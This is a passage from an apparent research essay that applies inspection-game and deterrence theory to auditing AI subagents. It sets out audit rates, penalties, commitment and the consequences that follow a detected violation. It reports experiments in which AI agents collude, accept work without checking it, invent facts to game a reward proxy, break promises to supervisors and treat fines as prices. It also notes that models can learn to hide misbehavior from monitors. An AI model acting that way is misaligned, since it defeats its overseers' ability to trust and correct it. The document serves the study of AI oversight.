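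False alarms also give the overseer a reason not to audit much above the threshold. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, when deterring fakers is worth the resulting false alarms, the firm makes the most correct decisions at the lowest audit rate that deters faking. Auditing above that rate only flags more honest applicants, and if the rate is high enough, honest people stop applying. In the running example, raising the rate from 13.2% to 30% would add about 168 audits and eight false reports a day, with no violations left to deter. Honest subagents might also waste effort trying to look innocent. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take excessive precautions when they fear being mistakenly found at fault.

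### Limits on the penalty

An overseer can only take away what a subagent has or cares about, just as a fine has no further effect once it exceeds a person's wealth. If a training reward has a fixed range, the largest penalty is the difference between its highest and lowest values. A subagent that disappears at the end of its task has no later earnings to lose. With a maximum penalty of 4, the overseer in the running example would have to audit 26% of tasks, about twice as many as with a penalty of 9.

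One way to work within such a limit is to penalize a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If the authorities impose a sanction only after a rupture, the expected sanction at that point must be $10 million, which the firm may be unable to pay. If they impose it for using the tank at all, $1 million is enough. Similarly, an overseer could penalize a subagent for running an untested script on live data, even if the script did no damage. Polinsky and Shavell also suggest charging a principal for whatever part of a fine its agent cannot pay. In a hierarchy of AI agents, this could mean penalizing the supervisor agent that assigned the task.

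The overseer can also reward work that passes an audit. In theoretical models of taxation and insurance, the best policy often combines random audits with rewards for people whose reports prove true. Suppose a subagent receives R whenever an audit clears its work, including the occasions when the audit misses a violation. The threshold becomes

q ≥ G / (dG + (d − f)(L + R)).

A reward of 9 for passing therefore lowers the threshold exactly as much as adding 9 to the penalty would, from 13.2% to 7.0%.

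People do not treat rewards and penalties as interchangeable in this way. Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, asked online participants to report the result of a virtual coin flip, and paid them more for one of the two results. The percentages here are for the 815 participants who had an incentive to lie. With no audits, 24% cheated. A 10% chance of an audit with a $1 penalty for cheating reduced this to 10%. When the same chance of an audit came with a $1 reward for honesty instead, 34% cheated, although the average payoffs from cheating and from honesty were the same as with the penalty. The lowest rate, 7%, came from a 1% chance of an audit that paid $10 for honesty and took $1 for cheating.

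Most participants were honest even though cheating paid more on average in every version of the experiment, so they had reasons for honesty that the threshold formula leaves out. The formula would have predicted their behavior poorly, and it might predict the behavior of AI agents poorly for similar reasons.

### Keeping a reason to prefer the smaller violation

Setting every penalty at its maximum creates another problem. A subagent that faces the same penalty for a small violation and a large one has no reason to stop at the small one. Economists call the incentive to choose the less harmful act marginal deterrence, an idea that goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping alone already brings the maximum sentence, the law gives the kidnapper no further reason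 to spare the victim.

Suppose the overseer in the running example can audit only 10% of tasks and cannot impose a penalty above 9. A subagent could gain 1 from skipping a test, or 1.5 from fabricating the whole test report. If both violations carry a penalty of 9, skipping the test is worth 0.2 on average and fabricating the report is worth 0.66, so the subagent fabricates the report. If the overseer cuts the penalty for skipping a test to 2, skipping becomes worth 0.76, and the subagent does that instead, which is still dishonest but less serious.

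However, the lower penalty of 2 would not deter another subagent that might gain only 0.5 from skipping the test, while a penalty of 9 would. Polinsky and Shavell note the general conflict that sanctions that rise steeply enough to discourage the worst acts may have to start so low that more people commit minor ones. The overseer can avoid part of this conflict by making the serious violation easier to detect, for example by having auditors look especially closely for fabricated results.

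*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) derives the best policy when the authorities monitor all acts at the same rate but can punish them differently. For less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and some very minor acts should be legal. But if the authorities can set the enforcement effort separately for each act, the best sanctions are equal, according to *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992). An audit of a subagent's whole task usually checks for every kind of violation at once, so it is closer to the case in which penalties should differ.

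Smaller penalties for less tempting violations need not weaken deterrence if the overseer already audits often enough to deter the most tempting ones. Suppose the maximum penalty is 99 and the most tempting violation is worth 10 to a subagent. The overseer then has to audit about 12.2% of tasks. At that rate, a penalty of 9.9 is enough to deter a violation worth 1, and a larger penalty would only increase the harm from false alarms.

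Graded penalties also affect what a subagent does after it breaks a rule. If skipping a test already carries the maximum penalty, a subagent that skips one can fabricate a log to hide it without risking further punishment, and doing so may reduce its chance of being caught. An overseer that wants subagents to admit violations therefore has to penalize admitted violations much less than concealed ones.

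## Committing to the audit rate in advance

An overseer that audits often enough to deter violations will rarely find any, and may start to doubt that the audits are worthwhile. If the subagents expect it to cut back, they have a reason to violate again. The overseer can avoid this problem by committing in advance to an audit rate that the subagents know and believe it will keep. In the running example, this lowers its expected loss by almost 90%, even though it audits no more often than before.

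### The inspection game

Game theorists began working on this problem in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of treaty inspections (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). In the simplest game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and an inspectee decides whether to violate, each without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs for one task in the running example, assuming the overseer can correct whatever an audit finds.

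| | Subagent complies | Subagent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits | Overseer loses 1, subagent loses 0.45 | Overseer loses 11, subagent loses 7 |
| Overseer does not audit | Neither gains or loses | Overseer loses 50, subagent gains 1 |

The expected loss of 11 is 1 for the audit itself plus 10 for the 20% chance of missing a violation that does 50 in damage. The subagent's expected loss of 7 combines an 80% chance of losing 9 with a 20% chance of gaining 1. Its 0.45 is the expected loss from a false alarm.

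In every cell of the table, one side would gain by switching, which produces the cycle described earlier. The game therefore has no equilibrium in pure strategies, so in equilibrium both sides randomize.

A player is willing to randomize only if both of its actions are worth the same to it. The subagent is indifferent when the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold, so the overseer audits 13.2% of tasks. The overseer's own indifference fixes the violation rate. Let c be the cost of an audit, H the harm from an undetected violation, and v the probability that a task contains a violation. Auditing the task costs c and leaves an expected harm of v(1 − d)H, while skipping the audit leaves an expected harm of vH. The two are equal when

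c + v(1 − d)H = vH, which gives v = c/(dH).

In the running example, v is 1/(0.8 × 50), or 2.5%, which means 25 violations a day. The overseer would do best to audit every task if violations were more common than this, and to audit none if they were rarer.

The subagents do not have to randomize deliberately. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, treat the violation rate as the share of a large population that violates. Members switch to whichever behavior seems to be working better for others, so they do not need to know the rules of the game.

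### Why a larger penalty leaves the violation rate unchanged

The penalty does not appear in the formula for v. If the overseer raises the penalty from 9 to 99, the equilibrium audit rate falls from 13.2% to 1.3%, but the subagents still violate on 2.5% of tasks. The overseer saves no money, because it spends about 119 less a day on audits but loses about 119 more to violations that the audits would have caught.

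Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this point against analysts who expect higher penalties to reduce crime. He argued that they treat a speeding driver's chance of being caught as fixed, like the chance of rain, even though police, unlike the weather, respond to what drivers do. He called this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" and found examples of it in work on regulation, economic sanctions and organizations.

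By the same reasoning, an overseer that wants fewer violations should change its own incentive to audit. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the violation rate from 2.5% to 1.25%. Perfect detection, with the audit cost unchanged, would lower the rate from 2.5% to 2%.

The argument drew several objections. In an exchange with Tsebelis, *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argued that the players meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook objected to a model with only two players. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1992) showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only if they choose among a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. In the running example, the change would be too large if the penalty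 fell below about 0.27, because even auditing every task would then not deter the subagents, and the violation rate would jump from 2.5% to 100%.

The effect of a larger penalty also depends on who benefits from it. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes inspecting more attractive and lowers the equilibrium violation rate. An overseer gains nothing by subtracting training reward from a subagent, so the paradox applies in full.

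If the auditor is itself an AI agent, the overseer can adjust the auditor's reward instead. Agarwal and colleagues show that in their game between a solver and an auditor, the equilibrium probability of good behavior depends only on the auditor's payoffs:

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false positive).

With a catch reward of 40, an audit cost of 1 and no cost for false positives, the solver violates 2.5% of the time, as in the running example. Doubling the catch reward halves this rate. But if false positives add an average of 0.5 to the cost of auditing sound work, the violation rate rises from 2.5% to 3.7%, because the auditor is less willing to audit and the solver takes advantage of this.

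### Moving first

In 1966, the mathematician Michael Maschler let the inspector move first by announcing its strategy and committing to it. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this arrangement leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalizes such games and reports that the inspector commits to the same random schedule it would have used without committing. The inspectee then acts legally as long as inspections remain, and the inspector is better off.

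The audits deter the subagents in the same way as before, but the overseer no longer needs violations as a reason to audit. Without commitment, some subagents have to violate in equilibrium, because otherwise the overseer would stop auditing.

Without commitment, the overseer is indifferent between auditing and not auditing, so its expected loss per task is the same as if it never audited, vH. Substituting c/(dH) for v gives c/d, or 1.25. The harm H cancels out because more harmful violations give the overseer more reason to audit, so they are rarer in equilibrium. With commitment, there are no violations, and the overseer's only loss is from auditing. The table assumes that a subagent complies when indifferent.

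| | Audit rate | Violation rate | Overseer's expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, penalty of 9 | 13.2% | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| No commitment, penalty of 99 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| Commitment, penalty of 9 | 13.2% | 0 | 0.13 |
| Commitment, penalty of 99 | 1.3% | 0 | 0.013 |

Becker's argument for rare audits and large penalties therefore depends on commitment. A larger penalty benefits an overseer only when it has committed to its audit rate. Das and colleagues prove a similar result for a principal that commits to its audit rates, showing that heavier penalties or audits that use fewer resources can only help it. They also find that a principal does no better by adjusting its rates to the pattern of reports it receives, under certain assumptions, including that no single agent can noticeably change that pattern.

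The assumption about indifferent subagents barely affects the overseer's loss. If they violated at an audit rate of exactly 13.2%, the overseer could stop them by auditing very slightly more often, and its loss would still be about 0.13. In the model that Das and colleagues use, where indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the principal, an optimal policy may not exist, because the principal can always do a little better by moving closer to the threshold but does much worse at the threshold itself.

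In practice, the overseer should commit to a rate well above the minimum needed to deter violations. A rate of 13% would be slightly too low, and if every subagent responded by violating, the overseer would lose about 45 per task. At 20%, it would lose only 0.20 per task. Even if it committed to auditing every task, it would lose 1 per task, which is less than the 1.25 it loses without commitment.

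An overseer can also commit to how strict its audits are. Avenhaus analyzes an inspector that always inspects but chooses the sensitivity of its test. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. If the inspector credibly announces the sensitivity, it does best to choose the lowest false-alarm probability that still deters violations, and the inspectee complies.

### Why successful audits look wasteful

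When every subagent complies, a month of audits in the running example costs almost 4,000. The auditors find no real violations and produce about 200 false reports. The audits may be why the subagents comply, but someone reviewing the budget could reasonably conclude that the audits are useless.

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer made a similar complaint, objecting that ticket inspectors on the city's public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that a single inspector would collect plenty of fines because many passengers would travel without paying, but if inspectors checked everybody, all passengers would buy tickets and there would be no fines. In his model, the best probability of a check is the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's actual figures roughly matched this.

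The same model predicts that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that fines fell short in Munich partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors in time. The shortfall could also mean that the inspections deterred fare dodging, since passengers who buy a ticket because they fear an inspection never pay a fine. Low revenue from fines is consistent with either explanation.

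An overseer may keep auditing without a commitment if it cares enough about the future. Stopping would save about 132 a day, but a single day on which every subagent violated every time would cost 50,000, as much as a year of audits. Luciano Andreozzi showed that a patient inspector can gain as much as one who can commit. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study an inspector who considers how today's enforcement will affect later crime.

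Patience works only if the subagents eventually respond to a change in the audit rate. A subagent that starts each task with a fresh context cannot notice that the audits have stopped. The effect might appear only after the next round of training, and by then the person who cut the audits may have taken credit for the savings.

### Ways to bind the overseer

An overseer of software agents can automate the decision to audit, so that nobody has to decide each day whether the audits are still worthwhile. When a subagent hands in its work, a program draws a random number and, with probability q, sends the work to an auditor. The subagents may know q, but, as *Blindfold* emphasizes, they must not be able to learn the result of a draw before they act.

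An audit program that the overseer can switch off at any time is a weak commitment. The overseer can strengthen it by requiring a second person to approve any reduction in the rate, and by announcing the reduction in the subagents' instructions before it takes effect. The overseer can still keep the option to raise the rate immediately, for example after an unexpected violation. An occasional increase does not weaken the subagents' reason to comply, which depends on their believing in a minimum rate.

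Reserving the budget in advance removes the overseer's motive to stop auditing. Suppose the overseer sets aside enough staff time and computing power for 132 audits a day and cannot use them for anything else. Skipping an audit then saves nothing, so c in the formula v = c/(dH) is effectively zero, and the overseer is willing to audit even when violations are extremely rare. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) examines how to choose such a budget when there are many inspectees.

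The overseer could also delegate the audits, but an auditor paid only for catching violations has little reason to examine the work of compliant subagents. The overseer should instead pay the auditor for each completed audit, and then needs a separate way to make sure that the audits are thorough.

A published record of past audits helps agents and outsiders check whether the overseer is keeping its promise. At a rate of 13.2%, 1,000 tasks should produce about 132 audits, with a standard deviation of about 11. A count of 120 would be unremarkable, but a count below 100 would be good evidence that the true rate had fallen. A smaller shortfall takes longer to detect. The record should cover completed audits as well as selected tasks, because an overseer could keep selecting tasks at the promised rate without examining them.

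### What the subagents have to know

A commitment to an audit rate can deter subagents in advance only if they know about it. The simplest way to inform them is to state the audit rate, the penalty and the conduct that triggers it in each subagent's instructions. Stating only the penalty could backfire, because a subagent that reasoned like a game theorist and did not know about the commitment might infer from a severe penalty that audits were rare.

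The subagents also have to believe the statement. One of DeepMind's mathematics agents dismissed a clear warning as a bluff. Including the recent audit record in the instructions would give a new subagent some evidence that the threat is real. Training under the announced audit rate could have a similar effect, provided the overseer keeps to that rate afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that language models respond to audit rules when they can see the consequences. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), five models played repeated games in which they reported how much different factors mattered, and some of the reports were audited. When the chance of an audit depended on what a model reported, the models more often gave a weight of zero to factors that mattered. The pattern was clearer in the two strongest models when the game lasted longer and cumulative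 feedback made the incentive easier to follow. The researchers treat this as evidence of the effect's direction and do not claim that the models reached an equilibrium.

The same study included a simulated agent that followed its incentives exactly. This agent also hid factors when its reports influenced the audits, but it reported truthfully when the researchers guaranteed a minimum audit rate that did not depend on the report. An overseer should therefore be careful about promising fewer audits to subagents that report few problems, because even a credible promise of this kind can encourage them to conceal problems.

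### Inspection games in the laboratory

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the penalty paradox on 196 people. The results appear in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) and in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009). Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz at the University of Leipzig. Half then became inspectees and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds.

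In each round, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors. The inspectees could steal from each other, and each had one inspector. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector lost 5 points for each inspection and gained 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 in the other 15. Some sessions started with the low penalty and others with the high one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the penalty from that of experience.

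In equilibrium, the theft rate should equal the cost of an inspection divided by its reward, which is 50% under both penalties. The inspection rate should equal the gain from theft divided by the penalty, so it should fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty rises. The inspection rate did fall, as Tsebelis would have predicted, but by less than in theory. The higher penalty also reduced theft, which the theory does not predict, and it seemed to reduce theft more than it reduced inspections.

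Rauhut found that people were slow to learn how their opponents were behaving. Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who made errors in learning from others or in choosing their own actions, and concluded that the participants probably made both kinds of error. In their view, punishment deters people because people are not fully rational in such games. If they are right, a large penalty might deter subagents less when the overseer has not committed to an audit rate and both it and the subagents are better at strategic reasoning than the participants were. The experiment did not test commitment, because inspectors decided again in every round whether to inspect.

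Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for violators with bonuses for people who complied. Standard theory predicts that in an inspection game, fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. In the experiment, fines did deter violations. The prediction about bonuses follows from the overseer's indifference between auditing and not auditing. If the overseer has to pay a bonus whenever an audit clears a task, auditing becomes more expensive, so the overseer is willing to audit only if violations are more common. In the running example, a bonus that cost the overseer 1 would raise the equilibrium violation rate from 2.5% to 4.8%.

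Commitment reverses the effect, because a bonus lowers the audit rate needed for deterrence and a committed overseer can audit at that lower rate. With the earlier bonus of 9, the overseer saves money as long as each bonus costs it less than about 0.94. A bonus given as training reward may cost it almost nothing.

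## Choosing consequences that change what an AI agent does

A penalty usually costs a person money, but a subagent has none, and it often stops running as soon as it finishes its task. A penalty can still deter an agent that anticipates it, or correct the model through training. The overseer can also remove the agent from the work or take away some of its powers, which helps even if the agent learns nothing.

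### Five possible consequences

After an audit reports a violation, an overseer can lower the agent's training reward, reject its work, withdraw its permissions, audit its later work more closely, or replace it.

| Consequence | Does it work by anticipation? | Does it change the model? | Does it remove anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower training reward | Only if the model has learned what training rewards | Yes | No |
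| Rejected work | If the agent wants its work accepted | Only if rejections feed into training | The bad work |
| Lost permissions | If the agent needs them for something it wants | No | Some of the agent's powers |
| Closer auditing later | If the agent expects more work and remembers the threat | No | No, but it catches more later violations |
| Replacement | If the agent wants to stay in use | Only if a different model takes over | The agent |

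Only the training reward directly changes the model's weights. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* describes an experiment on pricing programs that learned by trial and error to keep prices high without agreeing to do so. The researchers built a penalty for above-average prices into the learning rule, and as they increased it, this collusion fell almost to zero. But an overseer that rents its model from another company may have no way to train it.

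Rejecting bad work prevents the harm whether or not the agent learns from the rejection. The effect on later behavior varies between models. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez simulated a market with two sellers and compared three responses to high prices: recording them, asking the agent to revise them once, and vetoing them. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and revision requests brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under all three responses, apparently because it aimed just below the regulator's cap.

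Withdrawing permissions works on an agent that ignores threats. For example, a subagent that ran an untested script on live data could lose its write access. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* also suggests cutting off communication channels or shared memory, with heavier restrictions after repeated violations. But a false alarm takes useful access away from a subagent that did nothing wrong.

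Closer auditing deters only an agent that expects more work. Suppose the overseer in the running example audits 5% of tasks, but audits everything a subagent does after the first report against it. At the 5% rate, a violation is worth 0.6 on average, while an honest subagent under constant audit loses 0.45 per task to false alarms. A report therefore lowers the subagent's payoff by up to 1.05 per remaining task. Even so, the subagent would gain by violating unless it had at least 25 more tasks, so closer auditing would not deter one that handles only ten.

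### Penalties without training

A penalty imposed mid-job, with no training afterwards, can only work through what the agent reads. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested several such penalties on pairs of agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs were too long for the channel between them, so the agents should have rejected everything. However, each correct verdict earned 10 points, and accepting usually earned those points, so many pairs began to accept work based on a summary.

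For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at the point where both partners had done this twice. He then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted work without the complete log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
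| Each such acceptance costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message that names the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect. It only cancelled the usual reward for a correct acceptance, so a larger penalty might have had more effect. But the same 10-point penalty had a much greater effect on GPT-6-Luna when a message explained it, which suggests that an overseer should always tell an agent what it did wrong.

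Cahyono replaced one partner by wiping its memory, which worked only in part. When rewards had stopped, the wiped agent never accepted work without the log, but its partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When rewards continued, the pair often went back to accepting work without the log within five episodes. This happened in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini.

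The most effective change was to remove the cause, which was the limit on the channel. When Cahyono lifted the limit and planted faulty work, agents with the bad habit read the full logs, and they accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. An overseer should therefore check whether subagents have a practical way to follow the rule before choosing a penalty.

Agents may also fail to work out how a penalty affects their expected payoff. In another part of *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, the five models read a description of an audit rule and chose which of several reports to submit. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each report, the models nearly always followed the incentive. Without the list, they chose the truthful report much less often, even under the rule that favored it.

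In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a warden fined pricing agents for collusion. The agents had to pay the fines, but these had only a minor effect and did not always reduce collusion. The fines were generally a few percent of profits, so they may have been too small.

### When the subagents are copies of one model

The 100 subagents in the running example share one set of weights, so a penalty in training affects the next version of all of them, including those whose work nobody audited. A mistaken penalty also affects them all. At the deterrence threshold, the overseer audits about 132 tasks a day, or 1.3 per subagent. That would be very little feedback for 100 separate learners, but training can use all 132 results to adjust the one shared model.

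The other consequences affect only one copy unless the overseer extends them to the rest. Withdrawing one subagent's permissions leaves the other 99 with theirs. Replacing a subagent with a fresh copy erases its memory but keeps its weights. This may be enough to remove a bad habit that came from earlier messages, as in Cahyono's experiment. If the habit came from training, the new copy will have it too, and the overseer needs to retrain the model or switch to a different one.

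An audit record for a single subagent is of little use once that subagent has disappeared, so the overseer should keep records for each combination of model version, instructions and tools. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* warns that a developer could change 1% of a model's parameters and present the result as a new model with a clean record. An overseer that relies on outside models should therefore treat a slightly changed version as the same model until audits show otherwise.

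Shared weights also make a threat to withdraw the whole model much more likely to take effect. At an audit rate of 13.2%, a single violation has about an 11% chance of detection. If all 100 copies commit the same violation once, audits have a more than 99.99% chance of catching at least one of them, assuming the audits err independently. But the threat would deter a copy only if that copy cared what happened to the others.

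Sound work alone produces an average of 6.6 false reports a day, so the overseer needs a higher threshold than a single report for withdrawing the model. If violations rose from zero to 100 a day, the expected number of reports would rise from 6.6 to about 16.5, nearly four standard deviations above the normal level.

### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Becker's argument for rare audits and large penalties assumes that only the expected penalty matters. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) tested this idea while training a language model by reinforcement learning. The reward came from a small proxy model trained to predict which answers two larger reward models would prefer. The proxy could not check facts, and it gave higher scores to confident detail. The language model invented details about nonexistent laws, books and companies in 83% of test questions before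 the reinforcement learning and in 97% afterwards.

Audits partly fixed the problem. An audit replaced the proxy's score for an answer with the average score from the two larger models. If the proxy had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance, the audit also imposed a fine proportional to the excess. When the researchers raised the audit probability, they lowered the fine rate to keep the expected fine the same. Two separate judge models then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the later answers won.

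| Audit probability | Fine per unit of excess | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.666 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| 100% | None | 0.757 |

Across the three conditions with fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare audits with severe fines barely raised the win rate above its level with no audits. Most of the improvement came from raising the audit probability from 2% to 5%, and raising it from 5% to 20% added only 0.005.

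Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in the training signal. Each training step used 512 answers, and the researchers had set the tolerance so that about one answer in ten exceeded it at the start. At an audit probability of 2%, they audited about ten answers per step, so an early step typically included one very large fine. At 20%, an early step typically included about ten smaller fines.

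The size of the noise follows from the fixed expected fine. For an answer one unit above the tolerance, the fine is 1/p with probability p and zero otherwise. Its average is always 1, but its standard deviation is

√((1 − p)/p),

which is 7 at an audit probability of 2% and 2 at 20%. In the experiment, the most negative training signal for any answer was −28.7 at 2% and −7.5 at 20%. A few heavily fined answers therefore dominated the updates, and training discouraged everything in them, including what was good.

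Corrected scores alone could have improved the model, so the researchers tested auditing 5% of answers and correcting their scores without imposing fines. The win rate was 0.680, so the fines seem to account for most of the gain at that audit probability. The researchers did not run the same check at 20%, where corrected scores made up four times as much of the training signal.

The researchers also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy did. The win rate was 0.731 with targeted audits and 0.709 with random audits at 5%, but the difference could be due to chance. As the model changed, the two proxies disagreed more often, so the share of answers audited under the targeted method rose from the intended 5% to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, random ones raised the win rate by 0.0028 and targeted ones by 0.0026.

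A model might learn to stay just below the threshold for a targeted audit, as some taxpayers keep their reported income just below a level that brings closer scrutiny. Economists test for this by checking whether unusually many cases fall just below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers in that range than they expected under targeted audits, and 0.1% more under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

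The models in these experiments had just 1 to 2 billion parameters and did not know the audit probability. The results therefore show how audits work as a training signal, but they give little evidence of how a more capable model would respond to a threat it understood.

### Training a model to please its grader

Penalties in training can reduce violations without teaching the model to follow the rule for its own sake. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished.

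The researchers then gave the models a coding job in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. A model could finish only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the models could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

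The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues suggest that training such a model against bad behavior may only teach it what earns a reward in that setting. A subagent with this tendency might behave well on the kinds of work that auditors check and badly on the rest. Penalizing bad behavior that a monitor sees can also teach a model to hide it instead of stopping.

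Audits that miss violations during training may make this worse, because the violations then earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. They measured how much each model's choice between two harmless coding styles shifted toward the one the grader supposedly preferred. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the one trained to cheat.

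### When a stated fine becomes a price

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing agent, with instructions to watch costs. The agent had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest charged $2,800 but had no environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver. The agent's instructions also mentioned a state regulation on such purchases, and the researchers varied its wording and the fine.

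When the instructions said that the regulation required a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely but possible and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so some of the smaller drops, such as Kimi K2.5's from 100% to 93%, may be due to chance.

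The fine was too small to make compliance the cheaper choice. Complying cost an extra $2,400, while the expected fine was only $480 if "unlikely" means a 20% chance, as the researchers assumed. When they described a $7,200 fine as likely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a penalty can turn a prohibition into a cost-benefit calculation. They recommend leaving penalty figures out of the instructions for models that respond this way.

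The company would have paid the fine, so the experiment shows how agents weigh a cost to the organization they work for. A penalty in an agent's own training reward might affect its behavior differently. An overseer would still face a similar danger, because a subagent that knows the audit rate and the penalty can work out whether a violation is worth the risk.

The wording of the rule also mattered. When the instructions said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, Gemini 3 Flash complied 40% of the time, even with no fine mentioned. Evidence of enforcement also raised compliance in some models. With this neutral wording and the small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8% of trials, and in 92% when told that a similar company had been caught and fined. This is another reason for an overseer to publish its audit record.

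A firmly worded rule still needs enforcement. When a request came with an urgent deadline, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time under the neutral wording and the small fine. Adding an order to follow all laws, whatever the user asked for, restored full compliance in only one model. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares a written ban on collusion with a system of fines and credits in simulated markets. According to Cahyono, earlier work on such markets found that a ban in the prompt was unreliable, while an enforced ban worked.

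### Checking one claim in four

Audits also take less work if they check only part of each piece of work. Bańka and Chudziak tried this in their experiment with a trader agent and a risk-manager agent. The trader could make four kinds of claim about a deal, such as its purpose and whether the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited 30% of the proposals. When each audit checked one claim at random, 0.6% of the approved deals broke the rules. When it checked all four, 1.0% did, which is not meaningfully different.

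Bańka and Chudziak see this as a sign that the prospect of a random check on one claim can keep the whole report honest. However, bad approvals were below 1% even without audits, so audits had almost nothing to deter.

The payoffs also make deterrence an unlikely explanation. In the main version, the trader gained 1 from a bad deal that went through and lost 2 if an audit exposed it. If honest and misleading reports take the same effort, deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 1/3, but the risk manager audited only 30% of proposals. In another version, the gain was 2 and the loss 1, so the required probability was 2/3. Misreporting would have had a positive expected payoff in both versions, yet bad approvals stayed at 0.4% or less. The trader may have been honest for other reasons, or the risk manager's other approval rules may have stopped the bad deals.

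Checking one claim was also much worse at finding problems. Audits of a single claim reported no failures, while audits of all four reported a 26% failure rate. If one of four claims contains a violation and an error-free audit checks one claim at random, the detection power is only 0.25. With the running example's penalty and no false alarms, the deterrence threshold would then be 40%. The overseer would do better to audit fewer tasks in full unless each partial audit takes less than about a third of the resources of a full one.

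### Writing the rules and setting the consequences

It is safest to tell the subagent what it must do. "Run the full test suite before you hand in the work" is better than "untested work loses 9 points if an audit finds it", which presents the violation as an option the subagent may choose if it accepts the penalty. If the overseer also publishes the audit rate and the penalty, the two together should be well above the minimum needed for deterrence. In the running example, a violation loses the subagent 0.6 on average at an audit rate of 20%. Because models respond so differently, the overseer should test the instructions with and without the figures on the model it plans to use.

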